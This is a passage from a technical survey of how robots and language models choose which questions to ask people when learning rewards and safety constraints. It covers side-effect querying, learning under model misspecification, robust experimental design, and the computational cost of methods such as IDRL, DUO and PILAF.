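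The robot can therefore safely leave many questions unasked. Zhang and colleagues call a feature relevant if the best permitted policy would change it under some combination of answers. Their algorithm first finds the best policy when all unknown features may be changed, and notes which ones it changes. It then forbids changing various combinations of those features, finds the best remaining policy for each combination, and adds any new features these policies change. In the switch example, the carpet, two boxes and one door are relevant, but a third box and another door are not, because no best policy would change them.

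If the robot may interrupt the person only once, to ask about at most k features, it chooses the set of features with the smallest maximum regret. A set's regret is how much better the robot could have done by asking about a rival set of the same size. Its maximum regret is the regret when an adversary chooses both the rival set and which features are really acceptable. In simulated grids with ten carpets, the algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search. Its advantage over a greedy method was greatest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features.

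That method improves on a safe policy that the robot already has. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the robot starts without one and must ask as few questions as possible to find a policy that reaches the goal using only approved changes, or to prove that none exists.

Suppose a robot can take two routes to the switch, and both dirty the same carpet. One route also requires opening a door, and the other requires moving a box. There is a 50% chance that the owner will accept a dirty carpet and a 60% chance that they will accept each of the other changes. If the robot picks the route most likely to be acceptable and starts with the change the owner is most likely to accept, it asks about the door or the box first and needs 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the carpet first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal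 rules out both routes.

To find such questions, the robot keeps two lists. One contains the changes that each route requires. The other contains the smallest sets of changes whose refusal would block every route, here the carpet alone, or the door and the box together. The robot has a safe policy once the owner has approved at least one change in every blocking set. It knows that there is no safe policy once the owner has refused at least one change on every route. It therefore scores each change by its expected progress on both lists:

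Score = P(yes) · (share of remaining blocking sets that contain it) + P(no) · (share of remaining routes that require it)

The carpet scores 0.5 · ½ + 0.5 · 1 = 0.75. The door and the box each score 0.6 · ½ + 0.4 · ½ = 0.5. In simulated grids with 10 to 14 carpets, this rule came close to the lowest possible average number of questions.

The score can mislead when one outcome is much more likely. If the chance of approval is 90% for the carpet but 10% each for the door and the box, the rule starts with the carpet and needs 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the door or the box takes 2.09 on average, because two refusals would prove that no route is acceptable. A second rule, which also estimates how many questions remain, gets this case right and did slightly better in the tests.

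Both methods assume that the person's answers are correct and that features stay the same unless the robot changes them. For example, they would not prompt the robot to ask about a pan that someone else left on a hot stove. They also depend on the list of features, so they offer no protection against a danger that those features cannot describe.

### Learning a constraint from noisy answers

Zhang and colleagues also assume that one answer settles whether a change is acceptable. If people instead give noisy ratings of how harmful each option is, the robot has to estimate which options stay within a safety limit. This is a form of constraint learning. A constraint differs from a penalty in the reward because no gain can justify breaking it.

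When the robot knows how much each option gains, it needs to learn the constraint only well enough to identify the best permitted option. Suppose three routes gain 10, 8 and 5 points and have harms of 3, 0.5 and 0.9, and the limit on harm is 1. The robot has to establish that the first route is above the limit and the second is below it. The number of ratings needed grows with the inverse square of a route's distance from the limit, so the first route takes about 0.25 ratings and the second about 4, before constants and confidence factors. The third route would take 100, but the robot never has to rate it because the second route is permitted and gains more.

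If the second route's harm were 0.99 instead of 0.5, the robot would need about 10,000 ratings on the same scale to confirm that the route was safe. It might then treat the second route as forbidden and check the third.

### Asking about behaviour that never happened

A learner that can ask only about its own behaviour may have to cause an accident before it can ask about one. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoided this with a method called ReQueST, which constructs imaginary behaviour and asks a person to judge it. The learner first uses recorded behaviour to build a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then searches for the sequence of states and actions τ with the highest value of:

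J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

Here J measures how useful the question is, p is how probable the sequence is under the environment model, and λ controls how realistic the sequence has to be. The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The learner trains several neural networks on these labels and uses their average prediction as its reward function.

The ideal J would be EVOI, but that requires knowing the conditions in which the robot will act. The researchers assumed that these were unknown and used four substitutes:

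- The networks disagree most about the behaviour, so a label is likely to change their predictions.
- The behaviour has the highest predicted reward, so the person can catch mistakes that the robot would otherwise exploit.
- The behaviour has the lowest predicted reward, which gives the learner more examples of unsafe states.
- The behaviour is as different as possible from anything the person has already labelled.

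One experiment with ReQueST used a map with a goal in one area and a trap near the upper right corner. During training the robot started in the lower left corner, so it rarely went near the trap. In the test it started in the upper right corner and had to get around the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the robot never entered one. Two other learners asked only about real behaviour in the training environment, one following its current policy and the other moving at random. Neither learned to recognise any unsafe state, and their robots failed 75% of the time.

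The questions also corrected a mistaken reward before the robot acted on it. The first demonstrations ended at the goal, which was above and to the right of the starting point. The networks predicted even higher reward further up and to the right, so the behaviour with the highest predicted reward was in the upper right corner. The simulated user labelled that behaviour neutral.

This test favoured ReQueST because the researchers put the test robot near a danger that the training robot seldom met. When they tested the learned rewards in the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes worse. Asking about dangers the robot seldom meets can therefore waste effort if conditions stay the same as in training, as the EVOI calculation would suggest. All the users were simulated, and the results come from three runs per method.

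Which questions help also depends on the task. In a car-racing game, performance fell most when the researchers removed questions about behaviour with low predicted reward, because ordinary driving rarely produced unsafe states. On the map with the trap, performance changed only when they removed questions about disagreement. The map also required unrealistic sequences, since the robot had to ask about places it could not reach in one step, but in the racing game such sequences produced confusing images and realistic ones worked best.

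*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. A simulated robot had to collect up to three apples without falling off the edge of an arena. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, to provide data for the environment model. Judging imaginary behaviour took only 10 more hours. A contractor watched short clips and drew a curve showing how good each moment was. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and another 200 had especially high or low predicted reward.

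Training this way caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than a standard reinforcement learning method, in which the robot has to fall to learn. Most of the remaining falls were the contractors' mistakes while exploring. The robot collected two apples on average. Removing all the unsafe runs from the exploration data and collecting new judgements made no significant difference to the robot's safety.

The study shows that people can judge dangers that the robot has only simulated. But it compared its method with one that learns by experience, so it doesn't show how much the choice of clips contributed. The contractors also knew in advance what the danger was and had been told to mark it as bad.

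### Choosing both the situation and the kind of feedback

*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026) describes a method for a robot that knows its task but not which side effects people mind. The robot first chooses where to ask, then what kind of feedback to request. It might ask a person to approve an action, pick the safer of two actions, correct a movement or demonstrate a safe one.

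The robot groups similar states and selects "critical states" from each group. It selects more from groups where recent feedback differed most from its predictions, but always takes at least one from every group. It then chooses a kind of feedback to request for these states, favouring kinds that have been informative, that the person is likely to provide and that take little effort. Occasionally it tries kinds it has seldom used. From the feedback, it learns to predict whether each action has no side effect, a mild one or a severe one, and it adds penalties of 0, 5 or 10 respectively when planning.

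In three simulated tasks, the method did as well as or better than alternatives such as always using the least demanding kind of feedback. The researchers then asked 30 people to teach a robot arm to carry a soft toy and a rigid box past obstacles, some of them fragile. Each person tried four ways of choosing questions.

| How the robot chose questions | Average penalty (standard error) | Perceived workload, 1 to 7 |
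|---|---|---|
| Critical states, adaptive feedback | 3.83 (1.21) | 2.34 |
| Feedback chosen by information gain, allowing for human error | 5.00 (0.00) | 2.64 |
| Critical states, demonstrations only | 10.50 (0.37) | 2.56 |
| Random states, adaptive feedback | 11.55 (1.57) | 2.26 |

Replacing random states with critical ones cut the average penalty by two thirds, which is good evidence that the choice of situation matters for avoiding harmful side effects. The advantage over the information-gain method is less certain, because the gap of 1.17 points is about one standard error and the researchers reported no significance test for the penalties. The difference in workload between those two methods was not significant.

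The study provides less evidence about very rare dangers, because a severe side effect counted only twice as much as a mild one and the obstacles were in plain view. The robot also learns where to look from the side effects it has already found. Suppose a group contains 1,000 states, one of them dangerous, and the robot samples a single state from it in each of 20 rounds. The robot has about a 2% chance of finding the dangerous state. Its chances would be better if that state shared a feature, such as a fragile object, with dangers that people had already pointed out.

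## What happens when the possible rewards omit something that matters

A learner uses its own model to value a question, so a question about anything the model omits appears worthless to it. If two options differ only in an omitted feature, every candidate reward function scores them equally, and the learner expects the same answers whichever function is true. It therefore calculates that the comparison has no information gain or expected value of information, and that neither answer would change minimax regret.

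### A car that ignores comfort

Suppose a car learns how a passenger likes to be driven. The passenger's true utility is a + 2b, where a is the number of minutes a drive saves and b is its comfort. The car's model contains only a, so it learns a single weight w and scores each drive as w · a. The car can drive slowly and save 1 minute, or drive fast and save 3.

The car asks all its questions about motorway drives, where going faster reduces comfort only a little and b always equals −0.25a. The true utility there is a − 0.5a = 0.5a, so driving fast is the right choice. Suppose the car starts with a very wide prior and the passenger rates 100 drives, half of them fast, with random errors of standard deviation 1. The car will estimate w at about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.045.

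Later the car reaches a mountain road, where b equals −a. The true utility is now a − 2a = −a, so the slow drive is worth −1 and the fast one −3. The car scores them at 0.5 and 1.5, so it drives fast. It assigns almost no probability to being wrong, because w would have to be 11 standard deviations below its estimate for the slow drive to score higher. Asking more questions about motorway driving would make the car more confident in the same wrong choice.

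Omitting comfort from the model is worse than leaving a pear unrated. If the model had included comfort, the car would have learned from motorway questions only that the weight on a, minus a quarter of the weight on b, is 0.5. It would still be uncertain about mountain roads, and it could calculate that a question about comfort was worth asking before it drove on one.

### The questions determine the estimate

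When the model is right and the questions are varied enough, more answers bring the learner closer to the true reward, whichever questions it asks. When the model is wrong, the posterior settles on the reward function r that best predicts the answers to the questions the learner asked, which is the one that minimises:

Σ share(q) · D(true answers to q ‖ answers to q predicted by r)

Here share(q) is the proportion of questions of kind q, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For ratings with normally distributed errors, this means minimising the average squared error.

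Suppose a share p of the car's questions are about motorway drives and the rest are about mountain drives, with fast and slow drives equally common on both. The best weight is 0.5 for the motorway and −1 for the mountains, so the car's estimate settles at:

w = 0.5p − (1 − p) = 1.5p − 1

The estimate of w is 0.5 with only motorway questions and −0.25 with an equal mix, so in the second case the learned reward favours driving slowly everywhere. The choice of questions therefore affects the estimate itself as well as its precision.

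Researchers have studied this problem in Bayesian experimental design, which selects experiments much as a reward learner selects queries. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) notes that these methods are especially sensitive to a wrong model because they use the model both to gather data and to interpret them.

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) simulated people who chose between a gamble and a guaranteed zero. The learner assumed that people follow expected utility theory, which weights each outcome's utility by its probability. When the simulated people did so, choosing questions by information gain produced good predictions sooner than choosing them at random, though both methods ended up about equally accurate. When they instead followed cumulative prospect theory, in which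 people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, choosing questions by information gain produced worse predictions across the 200 gambles than choosing them at random.

In a simpler test, they fitted a straight line to data from a curve. In that case, the most informative questions depend only on the model and the prior, so the answers can't lead the learner to better questions. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) warns that such a learner may keep asking similar questions and collect poor data.

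Sloman and colleagues found that assuming more noise in the answers helped. In the curve-fitting tests, assuming ten times as much noise removed the disadvantage of adaptive questions. Almost all of this improvement came from the noise assumption itself, since it appeared even when the learner asked the original questions. However, a learner that expects noisier answers also learns less from each one.

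### When a narrow fit is the better choice

If every available model is wrong, there is a reasonable case for asking only about the decision at hand. The car has one weight for two kinds of road, so answers to questions about the mountains worsen an estimate that works well on the motorway. The table shows the average loss per drive, in points of true utility.

| Share of later drives on the motorway | Motorway questions only | Equal mix of questions | Equal mix, comfort in the model |
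|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Narrow questions do better when more than two thirds of later drives are on the motorway. The estimated weight is also positive only when more than two thirds of the questions are about the motorway, so the car finds the best single rule if the share of questions about the motorway matches the share of later drives there. For a similar reason, training predictions for a decision can beat ordinary estimation when the model is wrong.

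The advantage reverses if the mix of drives changes too much. It can also disappear even when conditions stay the same, if the learner asks about unusual cases, as in the gamble experiment. The advantage exists only because the model omits comfort. Once the model includes it, the broader questions do no harm and the car chooses correctly on both roads.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, prove a more general result, an upper limit on prediction error. This limit multiplies the effect of a wrong model by the largest ratio between how often a case occurs in use and how often it occurs in the questions. If mountain roads make up half of the drives but 1% of the questions, this ratio is 50. If the car never asks about mountain roads, the ratio is infinite and the result sets no limit on the error.

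They also identify a way for errors to cancel. Suppose the best reward function the model allows overrates an option by 2 points, and the learner's estimate for that option is 1 point lower than that function's value. The estimate is then only 1 point too high. Their method scores each question on its information gain, how well it keeps the set of questions representative, and an estimate of whether errors are likely to cancel there.

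In a test that fitted a straight line to a curve, combining information gain with representativeness led to better predictions than either information gain alone or random questions, and adding the third factor improved them further. The full method also did best at locating sound sources and at modelling how a drug moves through the body. Its questions in those two tasks were the least representative of all, so representativeness can't fully explain its advantage. The method also requires knowing in advance which cases will come up.

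### Guarding against the worst case

Other researchers choose questions that remain informative even if the model is somewhat wrong. In *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, Go and Isaac (2022) consider every prior within a set distance of the learner's own and select the question with the highest worst-case information gain across those priors.

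They illustrate this with two blood tests. Test A almost never misses the disease, but half of healthy patients test positive. Test B is wrong 18.4% of the time for both sick and healthy patients. If the doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having the disease, each test provides about 0.31 bits of information. If the true chance is a little lower, A provides less information than B, so a cautious doctor would choose B.

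This method considers only priors that spread their probability over the same reward functions as the original prior. If the learner's prior rules out every reward function that includes comfort, so do all the alternatives. Go and Isaac also treat the model of how people answer as certain.

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, allow both the prior and the answer model to be wrong. They describe a game in which the learner chooses questions and an adversary then alters the model within a limit. The learner's best response is to raise the probability of each answer to a power α between 0 and 1 before updating:

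New probability of r ∝ old probability of r · P(answer | r)^α

For example, a vote for the apple that would normally raise the robot's confidence from 50% to 73% raises it to only 62% when α is 0.5. As trust in the model falls, α approaches 0, at which point no question provides any information.

The method has a similar weakness when the possible rewards omit a feature. Its score for a question never exceeds the ordinary information gain, so a question about comfort still scores zero. A lower α would also slow the car's learning on the motorway, but the estimate would still approach 0.5.

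*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) replaces the probability of an answer with a loss function that can give suspicious answers less influence, and uses it both to choose questions and to learn from the answers. Their tests covered contaminated data and wrong assumptions about noise. In a test that involved learning someone's preferences from ten choices between baskets of goods, the method had low error whether or not the model was right. In the drug task, it did worse than the standard method when the model was correct, because it learned more slowly, but usually did better when the model was wrong. On their own version of the drug task, the method of Tang and colleagues had much higher error than the other methods when the model was wrong, so its earlier success on such a task may depend on how the model is wrong.

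Discounting suspicious answers could even hide an omitted feature. Suppose the passenger rates one fast mountain drive. The car predicts a rating of about 1.5, but the passenger gives about −3. That answer is the best evidence that something is missing, but a method designed to resist outliers would give it little weight.

### Wrong assumptions about how people answer

A learner whose model includes every relevant feature can still infer the wrong reward if it misinterprets people's choices. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

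The researchers simulated this with people who demonstrated routes across grids containing lava. They measured regret relative to a robot that had the correct list of routes each person could choose from. Mean regret was close to zero when the best route was available to the person and on the robot's list. When the list included the best route but the person couldn't take it, mean regret was 0.23 if the list also included every route the person could take, and 2.06 if it left some out.

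In the last case, the person's choice could be the worst route on the robot's list, so the robot concluded that they wanted long routes through lava. The median regret was zero, so such failures were uncommon, but the largest regret was 24.7. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list of options and checking it with the person. Comparisons largely avoid the problem because the robot chooses which options to show, though people can still overlook something.

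Errors in the assumed link between preferences and actions can also be serious. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call a model of this link robust if every reward function that could be inferred with it from a person's real behaviour is within a set distance of the true one. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

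Suppose someone would pick A over B 51% of the time, but a slight habit of choosing the option on the right lowers this to 49%. A learner that doesn't model the habit will eventually infer the opposite preference. This counts as the largest possible error on a measure that ignores the overall size of the rewards. The error does little harm if the person is nearly indifferent, but more if they care strongly and answer carelessly.

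*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists two ways to reduce such errors: adding detail to the model of behaviour by hand, or learning that model from data. But Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner can't recover both the reward and the model of behaviour from one set of data just by looking for the simplest joint explanation.

### Noticing that something is missing

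Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that users may consider features outside the model, but model the resulting answers as random mistakes. Random mistakes average out over many questions, but the effect of an omitted feature may not. A learner can instead treat a high rate of apparent mistakes as a warning that the model may be missing a feature.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) estimates the reward together with β, which measures how reliably people follow the modelled reward. If no candidate reward explains what the person does, the estimate of β is low for all of them, and the robot learns less from that input.

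In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee over a table. When they kept the cup away from a laptop, which was in the robot's model, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right explanation. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which were not in the model, the robot had low confidence in every explanation. But when the person was in a different position, some paths that avoided their body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the person was trying to avoid the laptop. The car makes the same mistake when it attributes the passenger's motorway ratings to time alone.

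In a second study, 12 people pushed the robot arm to correct its movements. Estimating β led to significantly lower regret than assuming a fixed value when the correction concerned an omitted feature, but made no significant difference when the feature was in the model. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes to the robot's behaviour, but not that it completed the task better. This makes sense because a robot that ignores a correction still hasn't learned what the person wanted. The method also can't distinguish an omitted feature from a wrong model of human behaviour.

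A similar check compares the learner's prediction errors with those that noise in the ratings would produce. On the motorway, the car's average squared error would be about 1, which matches the noise, so the model would pass. With an equal mix of motorway and mountain questions, the error would be about 3.8, so the model would clearly fail. A broad set of questions can therefore make the fitted weight worse for the motorway while revealing that the model needs another feature.

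The check needs questions that the learner didn't choose for their predicted value. Sloman and colleagues recommend both exploratory questions and formal tests of the model. If 1% of the passenger's drives are on mountain roads, 100 questions about randomly chosen drives have a 63% chance of including at least one mountain drive. As with questions reserved for changed conditions, the benefit depends on where the learner draws the questions from, and random questions about motorway drives alone would never reveal the problem.

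Zilberstein and colleagues ended each heart-allocation interview with ten random questions, but ten are too few to test one person's model. If the model's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on ten questions has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

### Finding out what to add

Once the learner detects a poor fit, it could switch to a richer model. Bobu and colleagues propose this for future work and note that it would take more data and computation. A richer model can make later omissions harder to detect, since it is more likely to contain a wrong explanation that fits, and it won't help if the missing quantity isn't among its inputs. According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), methods that rely on the modeller to supply a better model are at best a partial solution.

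People could point out the problem if the interface let them. Participants in the heart study could answer that two outcomes were "too close to call", and they did so for 12 of the 260 test questions. But the learner treats that answer as a near-tie. If a passenger used it to reject both mountain drives, the car would estimate that saving time has almost no value. An answer such as "neither" or "something else matters" should therefore prompt a follow-up question and leave the weights unchanged.

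The heart study also let participants explain their answers in their own words, but language models given these explanations predicted the test answers no better than the weighted sum did. Zilberstein and colleagues tried giving the models each person's learned weights, and using the models only when the two options had similar weighted sums, but neither change closed the gap.

| Prediction method | GPT-5.4 mini | Mistral 7B | GPT-6 Luna |
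|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and explanations | 64.6% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| The same, plus the learned weights | 72.3% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Language model for close calls only | 74.6% | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Weighted sum alone | 82.3% | 82.3% | 82.3% |

These results support using a simple formula for the six objectives, but they provide much less evidence about whether those six were the right ones. Every test question described outcomes by the same six numbers, so an explanation that mentioned a seventh concern, such as patients' quality of life, could hardly have improved the predictions.

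Language models could instead read the explanations and propose features to add, though this comparison did not test that use. Even a tentative proposal could change which questions the learner asks. Suppose a language model proposes comfort, and the car assigns a 5% probability to comfort having a weight of 2 and a 95% probability to it having a weight of 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, comparing two drives that save the same time but differ by one point of comfort would provide about 0.02 bits of information. After 100 motorway ratings, another comparison of the fast and slow drives would provide only about 0.001 bits, so the car would ask about comfort first.

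## Whether fewer questions repay the extra computation

Methods that target the decision save people's time but use more computing time, because they must find good policies for several candidate reward functions and repeat this as answers arrive.

Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), from Lindner and colleagues, normally computes five new candidate policies after each answer, so 20 ratings in the corridor tasks required about 100 policy computations. A run took about 40 hours, compared with two to three for the simpler methods. The version with a neural network reward model trained three candidate policies alongside the main one, so a run took about 80 GPU hours instead of 20.

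Some methods need even more computation. Expected policy divergence requires computing a new policy for every candidate question, so choosing among 1,000 questions takes 1,000 policy computations. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives algorithms with guarantees on the quality of the final policy, but they use a reinforcement learning solver as a subroutine, so their running time includes the solver's.

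### Updating the candidates less often

The learner can save time by keeping the same candidate policies for several questions. Lindner and colleagues reported running times for 20 updates and for one. The times below for two and four updates are estimates that assume every update takes equally long.

| Candidate updates over 20 ratings | Swimmer: regret | Swimmer: hours | Ant: regret | Ant: hours |
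|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 | 40 | 2.2 | 40 |
| 4 | 2.8 | about 23 | 5 | about 15 |
| 2 | 5.1 | about 21 | 8 | about 12 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Best simpler method | 11.8 | 2–3 | 15 | 2–3 |

Even with a single update, IDRL had lower regret than the simpler methods. For the swimmer, four updates seem the best compromise, because going from four to 20 would take about 17 more hours and lower regret by only 0.4, less than the standard error of either regret figure. For the ant, the same change would take about 25 more hours but lower regret by 2.8.

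The swimmer run still took 20 hours with only one update of the candidates, so updating them can't account for all the extra time. Lindner and colleagues attribute the rest to scoring each question by what it would reveal about the difference in return. Faster code might shorten the scoring.

The delay also affects the person answering. If 20 ratings take 40 hours, that person would wait about two hours between questions and could not finish in one sitting.

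### The price at which saving an answer pays

If two methods reach equally good policies, the one that needs more computing is cheaper overall when an answer costs more than:

Break-even price = (extra computing hours × price per hour) / answers saved

Suppose a GPU costs $2 an hour, and the simpler method can use additional answers without training for longer. The neural network version of IDRL needs 60 extra GPU hours, or $120. The table uses illustrative wages to show how many comparisons IDRL would have to save to cover that cost.

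| Who answers | Cost of one comparison | Comparisons IDRL must save |
|---|---|---|
| Paid worker, $20 an hour, 15 seconds each | $0.08 | 1,440 |
| Skilled worker, $60 an hour, 30 seconds each | $0.50 | 240 |
| Specialist, $150 an hour, 1 minute each | $2.50 | 48 |

IDRL used 1,400 comparisons in these tests. With the cheapest answers, its extra computation would be worthwhile only if a simpler method needed more than twice as many comparisons to do as well. If a specialist answered the questions, a saving of about 3% would be enough. The saving is uncertain and varies by task. In HalfCheetah, IDRL did worse than random questions, so the extra computation would not be worthwhile however much each answer cost.

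The same calculation for the swimmer gives about 37.5 extra hours. If the computer costs $0.50 an hour and IDRL saves 20 ratings, the break-even price is $0.94 per rating. With four updates instead of 20, the break-even price falls to about $0.52. These prices are low for an expert's judgement, so the extra computing is easy to justify if IDRL does save that many ratings and the delay is acceptable.

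### Computing the policies in advance

A learner can also compute a set of policies before it asks any questions. For a driving task, Lindner and colleagues drew 200 reward functions from the prior, computed a policy for each, and used all pairs of these policies as possible questions. They still ran a solver during learning, but used a stored policy whenever it scored better than the solver's result.

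If the environment stays the same, the learner could reuse the stored policies for every new person. Computing five policies after each of 20 answers per person would take 10,000 policy computations for 100 people, compared with 200 for the stored set.

A stored set of policies can still support questions about how the policies differ, so it tracks the decision well as long as it contains good candidates. It is more likely to lack them as the posterior narrows. If the answers rule out all but a region with 1% of the prior's probability, a set of 200 will contain two policies from that region on average, and there is a 13% chance that it contains none. The learner would then have to compute new policies. This is more likely when the reward has many unknown weights, such as the 39 in the corridor.

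### Asking about what the current policy does

One approach reduces computation by using only the policy that the learner is already training. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* drew its questions from recent experience so that they matched that policy. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to older runs that resemble what the policy would do now.

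DUO scores each stored run by the sum of the log-probabilities that the current policy gives to its actions. It samples only from runs with above-average scores, with higher-scoring runs more likely to be chosen, then cuts them into clips and pairs the clips at random. Three reward networks predict which clip the person will prefer. DUO discards a pair if all three predict the same choice and ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability. For example, predictions of 30%, 50% and 80% give a gap of 50 points, while predictions of 48%, 50% and 52% give a gap of 4. The second pair is probably a near-tie, so DUO gives it low priority. Finally, it groups similar pairs and shows the person one pair from each group to compare.

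On seven simulated robot tasks, DUO did better than five other methods in most cases. In a door-opening task, all the methods performed about equally well by the end, but DUO needed only about 2,760 comparisons, while the others used almost their whole budget. The paper gives that budget as both 4,000 and 5,000, so DUO used roughly 30% to 45% fewer comparisons. Some of DUO's advantage came from spreading its comparisons over more of the training. When the researchers gave the other methods a similar schedule on a walking task, all of them improved, though DUO stayed ahead.

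In another test, one person who already knew the task answered 150 questions for DUO and 150 for PEBBLE, the method DUO builds on. The robot trained with DUO stood and waved a leg in all ten trials, while the one trained with PEBBLE could hardly stand.

The researchers call IDRL promising but computationally demanding, and did not include it in their comparison. DUO's queries are less closely tied to the decision because they depend on where one policy goes rather than how plausible policies differ. If the food robot already takes the apple route almost every time, DUO would favour clips from that route, so it might ask the person to compare the cherry with the apple. The useful comparison is between the apple and the corn, but the corn rarely appears in those clips. DUO works better while the policy is still exploring both routes.

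### Cheaper sampling of reward functions

IDRL also has to sample reward functions from a posterior, which takes a lot of computation for a neural network. A full covariance matrix for 5,000 weights would have 25 million entries. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* tracks uncertainty in only 200 directions, which reduces the matrix to 40,000 entries.

Its method, PreferenceEKF, trains the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons and records how the weights change. It finds the 200 main directions of change and keeps a normal distribution over positions along them. After each answer, it updates this distribution with an extended Kalman filter, which uses a linear approximation of the Bradley-Terry model near the current estimate. Each update uses only the newest answer, so the method does not have to retrain on earlier ones.

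Learning from 60 comparisons took 12 minutes, compared with 355 minutes for a Laplace approximation of the whole network and 780 for a sampling method applied to its last layer. Training an ensemble of five networks took about five times as long. Choosing informative questions added only about two of the 12 minutes, since learning from random questions took ten.

Choosing the questions helped very little. On a measure of how quickly predictions improved, chosen questions beat random ones by 0.01, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). With an ensemble, the gain was 0.12. Policies performed about equally well regardless of which method had learned the rewards they were trained on. With answers from real crowd workers, none of the five methods did better with chosen questions than with random ones.

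PreferenceEKF doesn't choose questions by their effect on the decision. It could supply reward functions to a method that does, but that method would still have to compute a policy for each one. In the neural network version of IDRL, most of the extra time went to training candidate policies, and faster sampling would not shorten that training. PreferenceEKF might fit better with the approach of Ellis and colleagues, which compares sampled reward functions by how they rank a fixed list of runs and needs no policy training.

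### Reward models for language models

Training a policy for every candidate reward is infeasible for a large language model. Collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes about 313 batches, so training five candidate policies after each batch would require more than 1,500 training runs. The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues describes active learning in this setting as a way to make the estimated reward model more accurate, which is a different goal from improving the policy.

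In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) choose questions from pairs of responses written by the current language model. For each prompt, a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model writes 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to the reward model, predicts which response in each pair a person would prefer. The learner asks about the pair on which these predictions vary most, then updates both the reward model and the language model after each batch. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

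This method matched ordinary training on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. The computation it requires also seems modest. It generates 16 responses for each question and another 16 for an additional policy update, for a total of 640,000 responses for 20,000 comparisons. Ordinary training generates two responses for each question and two for policy training, for a total of 800,000 responses for 200,000 comparisons.

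The tenfold saving came partly from better questions and partly from updating the language model continuously. To isolate most of the effect of question choice, the researchers tested a version that updated continuously but picked two of the 16 responses at random. It did better than ordinary training but worse than the full method. The paper's headline gain of 1,000 times is a projection to a million comparisons. A larger reward model supplied all the answers and judged the results, so the saving with real people is unknown.

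Although the questions are about responses that the current model might give, the score measures uncertainty about preferences, not the value of changing the policy. If one of the 16 responses is clearly the best and the learner is unsure which of two poor ones is worse, it may ask about the poor ones. The answer would not change which response is best, though it could slightly affect training, which adjusts the probabilities of many responses.

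### Matching the questions to the training objective

In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) link the questions more directly to the policy. They study direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The goal is a high true reward after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Let d* be the true difference in reward between two responses and d the difference implied by the current model. Training on a comparison changes the model in proportion to σ(d*) − σ(d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Improving the true objective calls for a change in proportion to d* − d instead. For small errors, the two are related by:

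σ(d*) − σ(d) ≈ σ′(d) · (d* − d)

The slope σ′(d) is greatest at a tie, so ordinary training gives too little weight to errors on pairs with large differences. The theoretical version of PILAF compensates by sampling such pairs more often, in proportion to 1/σ′(d). Compared with ordinary sampling, this makes pairs with a three-point difference about 5.5 times as common relative to ties. The factor 1/σ′(d) cancels the slope, so training moves the model in approximately the direction that most improves the true objective.

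The practical version draws half of its pairs from the current model. For the other half, it pairs a response from a version of the model pushed further from the starting model with one from a version pulled back towards it. It needs no candidate policies.

The researchers tested this on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using another reward model in place of people. The scores below are the reward minus the penalty, so higher is better.

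| Source of the two responses | Generation cost per pair | Score, answers collected in rounds | Score, answers collected continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 2 | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight, by the model's implied reward | 8 | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| Current model and starting model | 2 | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | 3 | −12.30 | −6.42 |

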